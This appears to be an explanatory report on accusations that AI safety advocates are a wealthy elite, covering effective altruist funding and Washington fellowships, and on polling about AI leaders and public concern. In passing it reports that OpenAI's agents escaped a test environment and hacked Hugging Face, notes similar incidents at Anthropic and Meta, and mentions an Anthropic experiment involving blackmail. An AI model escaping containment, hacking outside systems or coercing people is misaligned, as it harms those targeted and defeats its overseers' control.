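People who warn about AI also have rich backers, and their opponents accuse them of much the same thing. The accusation is that a small, wealthy circle with odd beliefs frightens the public and pushes its own rules on everyone else. In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). A White House memo then accused the effective altruism movement of putting "shrimp over families" (AFP, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

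A billionaire president and his investor allies can campaign against an elite without contradiction under Mudde's definition of populism, because money alone does not put anyone in the elite. The slogan also comes close to meeting Müller's test, since it implies that effective altruists are not quite American.

### Effective altruism and its money

Effective altruism is a loose movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. It draws on the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you ought also to make sacrifices for strangers far away. The movement took shape in the late 2000s around organisations such as GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026). Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada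 de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that donors have since given more than $2.6 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell expects this to save over 340,000 lives.

Some effective altruists are longtermists, who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. This leads them to AI because even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could save many people. If ten trillion people could live in the future, lowering that risk by one in a million would save ten million lives on average, far more than GiveWell's total. The Economist objected that nobody can reliably weigh such enormous and uncertain numbers, in an editorial that Hindustan Times also ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*.

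The largest donors to AI safety are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which made AI safety a priority in 2016 and gave OpenAI $30 million the next year. Its AI safety grants came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is another large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried was also one until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and he later went to prison for fraud.

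AI is only one of the movement's causes. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years. That may soon change if Coefficient Giving keeps expanding at its current rate.

### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money, including nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI developers,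 also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

Critics saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to write laws about itself. Open Philanthropy replied that it did not choose or place the fellows, and that neither it nor its grantees acted for financial gain. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. There is some reason to doubt this, because Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also promised ideological diversity.

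Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the Politico report, called the influence covert. That is too strong for the fellowships, since Horizon described its fellows on its own website. "Covert" better describes how, in April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND think tank, circulated a plan for licensing AI. He said about 40 congressional staff had seen it, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring. RAND said the plan was unfinished and that its funders do not influence its conclusions.

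Horizon has grown since then. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in November 2025, counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Stretton's complaint is about private donors paying for legislative staff, and it would apply even if every fellow were sceptical of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Some fellows have published essays attacking those arguments, so the funding has not produced uniform opinions.

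### How the sums compare

Whether the safety side counts as rich depends on the comparison. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is eight times the $125 million that the industry-backed network Leading the Future says it raised in the second half of 2025 (quoted in HR NEWS, 2026). That comparison understates the industry's relative political spending, because it leaves out ordinary lobbying and because much of the $1 billion pays for research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation that studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

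Beside the business of building AI, all these sums are tiny. Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

The AI safety movement is no longer a poor underdog, though. Some of the industry's money will soon go to charity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the share price on the first day of trading, that comes to at least $112 billion. Coefficient Giving would need about a century to give away that much at its 2026 rate. The pledges are not specifically for AI safety, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put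 tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years.

### Sacks and Tan on capture and ideology

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI "czar" and still advises him, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was claiming that Anthropic scares governments into passing rules that it can easily follow but startups and open-source developers cannot. This differs slightly from the usual meaning of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to police it.

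This could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. That is 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but 40 per cent of the revenue of a startup that takes in $50 million.

Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, and the startup in the example would pay nothing under those exemptions. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also opposed licensing, a kind of rule that a company would want if it hoped to shut out competitors, saying in 2023 that it "looks like picking winners".

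These replies answer the simple version of the charge, but they do not show that every rule Anthropic supports is harmless to competition. An exemption for small companies does not help a large rival that wants to release open-weight models. The only way to find out is to read each bill. Even a rule that favours big companies may be worth having. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety laws than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

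In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, and that Anthropic's employees especially may not be allowed to. He thinks a company that wanted to spread fear would encourage them to talk about it. This is decent evidence that the companies don't want this, but a company might also discourage such talk so that its executives control the message.

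In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), the technology investor Garry Tan blames the safety movement for the attack on Altman's home and describes "an ideology backed by billions". He cites more than $1 billion in spending on AI risk and a cryptocurrency donation of over $660 million to the Future of Life Institute. He argues that organisations whose funding depends on belief in extinction will never publish good news.

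The incentive Tan describes is real, but it applies to almost any cause, and technology investors have the opposite incentive. Donors amplified but did not invent the belief that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, has been giving that warning since the 2000s, well before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority.

Tan's charge is also in tension with the capture charge. If Anthropic's warnings are a trick to hobble competitors, its leaders need not believe them, whereas an ideologue does. Sacks makes both accusations. A sincere believer can still profit from a law, but evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere does not show that their warnings are a trick.

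### Weiss-Blatt on manufactured panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has spent years tracing grants to groups that warn about existential risk. In Techdirt's *2023*, she described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that effective altruist organisations had funded with half a billion dollars. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that by November 2025 her estimate had passed $1 billion and she had mapped hundreds of groups. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was "top down" and had no grassroots. Sacks calls it the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and blames it for the public's distrust of AI. As evidence, he cites a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States.

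Weiss-Blatt's account of the money is largely sound, and Coefficient Giving's own figures now support it. The evidence that the money caused the panic is much weaker. China and the United States differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants, including what people can safely tell a pollster. And for about a decade the donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). After all that spending, the Seismic Foundation, itself a safety group, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses. If the donors were trying to make ordinary people fear extinction above all, they had little success.

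Her description fits the last two years better. Safety groups now pay people who make online videos. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator. A fellowship in Berkeley required creators to spend eight weeks devoting 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. One YouTuber, Drew Spartz, changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title of a video about an Anthropic experiment, and the video went from a flop to 10 million views. Viewers have good reason to want to know who pays for such videos. But the groups are also taking advantage of existing anger at AI companies.

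*The Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper, goes further in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which alleges a "premeditated effort" to exploit the alarming events of summer 2026, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Much of its evidence is personal and financial ties, such as shared donors, past jobs and accounts on an effective altruist forum. These ties show that the campaigners know one another but don't establish a secret plan. The incident would also have been alarming whoever publicised it.

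### What a donor's identity can show

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that when wealthy people agree a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". His logic is sound, because how dangerous AI is doesn't depend on who pays for the research. Anyone can also check some of the research, for instance by repeating an experiment on a public model.

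Funding matters more when the public has to rely on an expert's judgement, as it does with any estimate of the chance of extinction. Funding also affects which questions researchers study. If a donor pays for ten studies of how AI might escape control and none of why it might not, the research as a whole will be one-sided even if all ten studies are honest.

Donors with ties to AI companies may also have biased the safety movement the other way, toward milder demands. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company, fears that many people in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would really hurt them. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion among effective altruists, one commenter cited the campaigner Holly Elmore's complaint that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public advocacy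 for a pause because they could lose influence.

### TESCREAL

The third version of the charge comes from critics of the whole industry, who see AI developers and safety advocates as members of one elite. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the label TESCREAL in 2023. As DAIR's *TESCREAL* explains, it is an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

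- Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits.
- Extropians are an optimistic branch of transhumanists who expect life and intelligence to keep expanding.
- Singularitarians expect superhuman AI to transform the world abruptly.
- Cosmists, in the modern sense, look forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through space.
- Rationalists are members of an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky.
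- Effective altruists and longtermists supply the last three letters.

In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above human level, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices, including racism and classism, remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety.

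The claim of a shared circle is well supported. Effective altruists helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed people who understood the danger should control the technology. The Economist's editorial argues that they probably made AI advance faster by creating more competitors.

The claim of shared beliefs is weaker. Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree sharply, since Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build superintelligence and Amodei runs a company that may build it. Effective altruists have also raised billions for the global poor, which is hard to reconcile with an account that links them to eugenicists. Longtermists are easier to criticise, because by their arithmetic imaginary future people can matter more than poor people alive today. But even if these groups' ideas had disreputable origins, that would not show that their warnings about AI are false.

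Gebru and Torres's advice to build only systems for defined tasks does not depend on the history of eugenics, and many campaigners for a halt to superintelligence could accept it. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, makes a related criticism without relying on that history. It argues that a focus on humanity's survival looks neutral because hardly anyone disagrees with the goal, but avoids difficult democratic choices.

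### Anthropic's critics on both sides

All three versions of the charge involve Anthropic, whose early investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei identifies as an effective altruist. But nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group.

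Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* attack Anthropic for racing to build what it fears, while the Trump administration attacks it for holding back. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had Anthropic in mind when he criticised AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", according to *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026). The company had already angered the White House by opposing a law that would have overridden state regulation of AI, and by barring some police uses of its models. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) objects that the share sale made a group of effective altruists very rich.

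Anthropic sells the technology it warns about, so people who want AI to slow down object to its sales and people who want AI to speed up object to its warnings. Criticism from both sides sometimes makes the company look moderate, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic has found the right balance, since the company could be building too fast and also supporting bad laws.

Anthropic is in effect asking the public to trust that its leaders will handle a dangerous technology better than others would. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models. The Economist, which is much friendlier to effective altruism than Sacks is, was also alarmed that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI.

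The founders' donations could make that trust harder to earn. In September 2026 a viral post by Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR refuses money from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models for testing. Once Anthropic's founders start giving away their fortunes, METR will have to decide whether a donation from one of them counts as money from the company.

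## What polls say about named AI leaders

Americans who have an opinion of an AI leader usually have a low one, but most people have no opinion of some leaders. This is one reason polls about the same person can differ so much. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that 13 per cent of American adults had an unfavourable opinion of Amodei in April 2026. In August, Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names as fears over jobs* reported that about 76 per cent of young adults did not trust him to act responsibly on AI. Both results could be right, and most of the gap probably comes from the answer options each pollster offered.

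### How many people have an opinion

The polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults from 21 to 23 April 2026 how favourably they viewed several technology executives, and showed each executive's company next to their name. People could choose one of four ratings from "very favorable" to "very unfavorable", or say they were neither or were not familiar with the person. Half were not familiar with Amodei, compared with 31 per cent for Altman (*Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026) and 2 per cent for Musk (*Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*, 2026).

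| Per cent of adults | Amodei | Altman | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not familiar | 50.2 | 30.6 | 2.4 |
| Neither favourable nor unfavourable | 24.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 |
| Favourable | 12.5 | 17.7 | 34.1 |
| Unfavourable | 13.3 | 27.8 | 47.3 |
| Net favourability | −0.8 | −10.1 | −13.2 |
| Unfavourable, among people with an opinion | 52 | 61 | 58 |

Net favourability is the favourable share minus the unfavourable share. The bottom row leaves out everyone who was neutral or unfamiliar, so for Amodei it is

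13.3 ÷ (12.5 + 13.3) = 52 per cent.

Musk had the worst net favourability, largely because nearly everybody had an opinion of him. Among people with an opinion, Altman did slightly worse than Musk, but the difference could be chance. About 516 of the 2,000 respondents had an opinion of Amodei, so the margin of error on his 52 per cent is about four and a half points, and opinion of him may well have been evenly split. Nearly half of the people who knew of him were neutral, compared with a sixth of those who knew of Musk.

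Name recognition also depends on how the pollster asks. Someone who has seen Altman's name in a headline might still say they are not familiar with him. YouGov's ratings of public figures gave Altman a "fame" score of 46 per cent, well below the 69 per cent who said they were familiar with him in Verasight's poll. Xi Jinping's fame score on YouGov was 68 per cent.

Many people do not know the AI companies either. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, showed 2,187 registered voters a list of companies and asked which ones they had heard of. At least 92 per cent had heard of each of the five Big Tech companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta). The share was 74 per cent for OpenAI, 54 per cent for Nvidia, 47 per cent for Anthropic and 15 per cent for xAI, Musk's AI company. Only 1.8 per cent claimed to have heard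 of Moros, an invented company on the list, which suggests that few respondents were bluffing.

Verasight's 50 per cent for Amodei looks rather high beside these numbers, since it would mean that slightly more Americans knew of him in April than had heard of his company in March. One poll sampled voters and the other all adults, and Anthropic was in the news that spring. But some respondents were probably recognising the word "Anthropic" in the brackets.

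Almost everyone knows Musk, by contrast, but very few know xAI, and Verasight introduced him as the head of Tesla, SpaceX and X. His rating is therefore weak evidence of what people think of him as an AI developer.

### Net favourability in six polls

Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) has the best sample of any poll here. Pew surveyed 5,086 adults between 27 January and 2 February 2025, from a panel that it recruits by random sampling of home addresses. Fifty-four per cent had an unfavourable view of Musk and 42 per cent a favourable one. Two-thirds had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg and a quarter a favourable one. These shares and the few people who had never heard of the two men add up to almost 100 per cent, so Pew seems not to have offered a neutral answer like Verasight's.

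YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 adult citizens about Musk from 8 to 10 January 2026. Thirty-four per cent viewed him favourably, 54 per cent viewed him unfavourably and 13 per cent answered "don't know". There was no neutral option.

The Tech Oversight Project, an American group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, commissioned two more polls. Public Policy Polling surveyed 541 voters on 3 and 4 June 2025 for *Three-quarters of Americans see through tech CEOs' MAGA posturing*. Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 registered voters from 17 to 19 December for the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) and asked for their "overall opinion" of Zuckerberg and Altman. For Altman, 44 per cent chose "don't know/no opinion", one of five possible answers.

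The consultancy Veleonis and the polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline from 2 to 4 May 2026. Veleonis published the results three months later in *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026).

| Net favourability | Zuckerberg | Altman | Amodei | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | −42 | | | −12 |
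| Tech Oversight Project, June 2025 | −59 | −36 | | |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | −16 | −4 | | |
| YouGov, January 2026 | | | | −20 |
| Verasight, April 2026 | | −10 | −1 | −13 |
| Veleonis, May 2026 | −66 | −51 | −33 | |

Among people with an opinion of Musk, 56 per cent were unfavourable in Pew's poll, 61 per cent in YouGov's and 58 per cent in Verasight's. The range is narrow for three pollsters over 15 months, which suggests that most Americans made up their minds about him some time ago.

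Zuckerberg is just as famous, yet his figures run from −16 to −66, and Altman's from −4 to −51. The sponsor's stance doesn't seem to explain the spread, because the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against technology companies, commissioned both the second-harshest poll of Zuckerberg and the mildest. Morning Consult asked about the two men straight after seven statements about AI, five of which described harms such as lost jobs and damage to critical thinking. If anything, that should have made the answers more hostile. The difference more likely comes from how each firm finds its respondents and from the small sample in June, although neither obviously accounts for a gap of 43 points.

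The Veleonis figures are even harder to reconcile with the other polls. Amodei's net rating of −33 means that at least 33 per cent of voters dislike him, but less than two weeks earlier Verasight found that 13 per cent of adults did. Different answer options cannot explain the gap, because even among people with an opinion in Verasight's poll, Amodei's net rating was only −3 and Altman's was −22. Veleonis polled registered voters, who follow the news more than other adults, and the people who answered its text message about AI and data centres may have been those who were already annoyed about them. Veleonis, which advises companies on public opinion, gave only the net figures in its press release. It would be unwise to rely on the −33 until another pollster finds something similar.

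The executives' ranking varies much less from poll to poll than their ratings do. Zuckerberg ranks below Altman in every poll that covers both, and Altman ranks below Amodei in both polls that include Amodei. A single poll can therefore show which leader Americans like least, but it is a poor guide to how much they dislike him.

### Party and age

Americans' views of Musk split by party much more than their views of Zuckerberg. In Pew's poll, 73 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican had a favourable view of Musk, compared with 12 per cent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. At the time, Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's project to cut federal spending. Sixty per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg.

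In the Tech Oversight Project's June 2025 poll, 54 per cent of Democrats, 34 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of independents disapproved of Altman. Independents also had the highest disapproval of Zuckerberg, at 82 per cent. One would expect this if part of the hostility comes from people who distrust all elites. But 541 voters split three ways leaves only about 180 in each group, and the press release contains at least one mistake. It lists disapproval of Google's Sundar Pichai as 55 per cent among all voters, but 43 per cent among Democrats, 55 per cent among independents and 52 per cent among Republicans. Those three figures must average less than 55.

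Republicans are also more likely to trust most AI companies, according to Axios (2026). Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic. This would also complicate any comparison of the parties' views of Amodei, because a party that knows him better will have both more admirers and more critics of him.

Younger adults are somewhat more negative about Musk and Zuckerberg than older adults. Pew found that 67 per cent of people under 30 had an unfavourable view of Musk, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 30 to 49 and 49 per cent of those 50 and over. Republicans account for this difference, with 47 per cent of those under 30 disliking Musk but only 16 per cent of those 50 and over. Democrats of all ages disliked him about equally. The age gap was smaller for Zuckerberg, whom 70 per cent of the youngest group and 62 per cent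 of the oldest viewed unfavourably.

### Why so many young adults said they distrust Amodei

The business news channel CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab polled 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 in August 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, quotes the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and gives one of the answers as "don't trust". Nine names followed, and a majority distrusted every one of them:

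- Alex Karp of Palantir, 81 per cent
- Peter Thiel, Palantir's chairman, 79 per cent
- Dario Amodei, 76 per cent
- Sundar Pichai, 74 per cent
- Mark Zuckerberg, 71 per cent
- Elon Musk, 70 per cent
- Jensen Huang, about 70 per cent
- Sam Altman, 69 per cent
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft, 65 per cent

Press reports of the poll sometimes differ by a point because some rounded the figures. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* put distrust of Altman at about 75 per cent, which is probably a mistake, since TechSpot reported that 31 per cent trusted him.

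TechSpot's figures for trust and distrust add up to 100 per cent for Amodei (24 and 76), Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Nadella, Thiel and Karp, so respondents apparently could not answer "don't know".

To see how much this could matter, suppose Verasight's respondents had faced the same two answers. The 12.5 per cent who liked Amodei say they trust him, and the 13.3 per cent who disliked him say they don't. That leaves 74.2 per cent who were neutral or had no idea who he was, and they now have to choose. If 85 per cent of them choose "don't trust", the total is

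13.3 + (0.85 × 74.2) = 76.4 per cent,

which is CNBC's result, without a single person having changed their mind about Amodei. And 85 per cent is not a far-fetched share. Most people would hesitate to say that they trust a stranger with a dangerous technology, and they need no grievance against him to hesitate.

The difference in wording also shifts the results in the same direction. Verasight asked for a general impression, while CNBC asked whether a person would behave responsibly in one difficult job. Someone may admire Huang for building Nvidia but not want to rely on his judgement about AI. "Don't trust" can also mean either that the respondent is suspicious of the leader or only that he hasn't earned their confidence yet.

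Age probably added something, though less than one might think. Under-30s in Pew's poll were 13 points more negative about Musk than all adults were, but only about three points more negative about Zuckerberg. Young voters are also more likely than older ones to have heard of AI companies (by 13 points in OpenAI's case), so fewer of CNBC's respondents would have been guessing about Amodei than the calculation above implies.

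Opinion may also have shifted between April and August. TechSpot's report on the poll mentions the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The size of any shift is unknown because neither pollster asked its question in both months.

The missing option can't fully explain the difference between the two polls on Musk. Even if everyone in Verasight's poll who was neutral about him or unfamiliar with him had chosen "don't trust", the total would have been only 66 per cent, compared with the 70 per cent CNBC found. Age, wording or events must also have contributed.

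The answer options seem to be the main reason Amodei's results differ between polls. He did better than Altman in the polls that let people decline to answer, but worse than Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg in CNBC's poll, which apparently didn't offer that option. It seems unlikely that young Americans had come to distrust him more than Zuckerberg when so many adults had never heard of him four months earlier. Nadella doesn't fit this explanation, because he isn't a celebrity either, yet he did best. Perhaps Microsoft's familiar name helped him.

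The safest reading of the CNBC poll is that about a quarter of young adults trust Amodei on AI. The other three-quarters include people who think he is dangerous and people who had never heard of him, and the poll doesn't distinguish between them. Wilkins's headline about passionate hatred goes well beyond what the poll shows.

### Individuals, or "Big Tech"?

People who have never heard of Amodei, but say they distrust him once they learn he runs an AI company, are judging AI company leaders in general. Amodei thinks most people do this. According to Common Dreams, he wrote in August 2026 that ordinary people do not trust companies, governments or the tech industry and always suspect "some new way to screw them over". He said the causes went back decades and AI was "just the latest iteration". This explanation suits the head of an AI company because it puts most of the blame on other people.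 It is also close to Brian Merchant's view that anger about AI extends older anger about the economy.

There is decent evidence for this. The nine executives CNBC asked about differ widely in fame, politics and line of business, but the most and least trusted were only 16 points apart. In the Veleonis poll, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by 20 points on average, yet all eight executives in the survey had negative ratings. Young people's mistrust also extends beyond technology. For Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), Generation Lab also asked 18- to 34-year-olds which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living. The most common answer was neither, at 36 per cent, followed by the Democrats at 26 and the Republicans at 22.

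But people clearly tell the famous executives apart. Republicans like Musk and dislike Zuckerberg, and in the Tech Oversight Project's June 2025 results, Tim Cook, then chief executive of Apple, had a net rating of −14 while Zuckerberg had −59. A general dislike of Big Tech cannot explain these differences. People seem to judge Musk and Zuckerberg as individuals, and Amodei, and to some extent Altman, largely by the kind of job they have.

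Pollsters can avoid the problem of unfamiliar names by asking about AI leaders as a group. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults from 6 May 2026 that listed good and bad statements about American AI companies. Only 12 per cent agreed that the companies' leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy", the lowest figure for any of the 16 good statements. But only 28 per cent agreed that the companies "are run by people who are not trustworthy", which ranked 13th of the 16 bad statements. At least 60 per cent therefore agreed with neither. More people chose complaints about what the companies do, such as spreading misinformation (39 per cent), threatening jobs (38 per cent) or putting profit before the public good (31 per cent).

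The 28 per cent is far below CNBC's 65 to 81 per cent, and again the format explains much of the gap. People working through a long list leave out statements they would accept if asked directly, so 28 per cent is probably too low. CNBC's figures are too high for the opposite reason. The true share of Americans who actively think AI leaders are untrustworthy is somewhere in between, but these polls don't show where.

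Morning Consult's brand tracking shows a similar pattern. In March and April 2026, 17 per cent of adults trusted Anthropic, 9 per cent distrusted it, and 73 per cent had no opinion. Laughlin warns that such opinions are not yet firm. The tracking also suggests that young adults are not uniformly hostile. A poll of 18- to 34-year-olds includes members of both Generation Z, who trusted AI brands least, with a net score of 4, and millennials, who trusted them most, with a net score of 18.

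Polls find more agreement about the power of technology companies and their leaders than about the leaders' character. In the Tech Oversight Project's December 2025 poll, 61 per cent of voters said technology companies have too much influence in Washington, and 19 per cent said they do not. Forty-nine per cent said Big Tech benefits most when the president makes AI policy, and 7 per cent said ordinary consumers and families do. Voters were more evenly divided about a White House dinner for Zuckerberg, Altman, Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos. Forty-two per cent thought such events give companies undue influence, while 35 per cent saw them as a chance for policymakers to hear from industry. In the group's June poll, only 7 per cent trusted Big Tech chief executives to make policy decisions that affect their lives.

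Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone in 2026 and asked whose interests AI developers represent. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 5 per cent said that organisations representing people like them are leading AI's development, and 47 per cent said the opposite. The remainder, almost half, took neither side.

None of these answers includes the moral judgement that Mudde's definition of populism requires. YouGov came closest to testing for it in January 2026, when it asked people to tick the words that describe Musk. Two-thirds ticked "rich", 36 per cent ticked "corrupt" and 33 per cent ticked "an innovator". Since 54 per cent had an unfavourable view of him, at least a third of those people did not tick "corrupt".

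### Other countries

Polls from outside the United States mostly concern companies and products. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* describes a survey in which 59 per cent of people in Britain had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 50 per cent for Big Tech and 64 per cent for social media companies. The British therefore seem to treat AI companies as a separate category. Opinions varied little by party but a great deal by how often people used AI. Among daily users, 41 per cent were favourable and 34 per cent unfavourable, while 76 per cent of those who never use AI were unfavourable.

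Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. It was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. These scores don't measure views of Altman, and a Nigerian who uses ChatGPT may never have heard of him. More Americans trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in the same spring that more of them disliked Altman than liked him. Still, people in countries as enthusiastic about the technology as Nigeria and India may not share Americans' feelings about the people who sell it.

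## How distrust of AI leaders relates to public concern about AI

About half of Americans are more worried than excited about AI, and a majority have little confidence in the companies that develop it. Surveys find that distrust and worry tend to go together, but the available studies don't follow both in the same people over time, so they don't establish whether one causes the other. The indirect evidence suggests that much of the worry does not depend on who runs the companies.

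### How worried Americans are

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since.

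Although the overall line is flat, concern among adults under 30 rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent. Young adults were the least worried group in 2021 and are now about as worried as everybody else.

Two other pollsters found a clear change for the worse in the past year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an annual survey with Bentley University, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll from March.

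| Per cent of US adults | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 37 in 2021, 51 in 2024 | 52 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs within 20 years (McClain and Park) | 64 in 2024 | 71 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40 in 2023, 31 in 2025 | 39 |
| AI will reduce jobs within 10 years (Gallup) | 73 in 2025 | 79 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44 in 2025 | 55 |
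| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 56 in 2025 | 70 |

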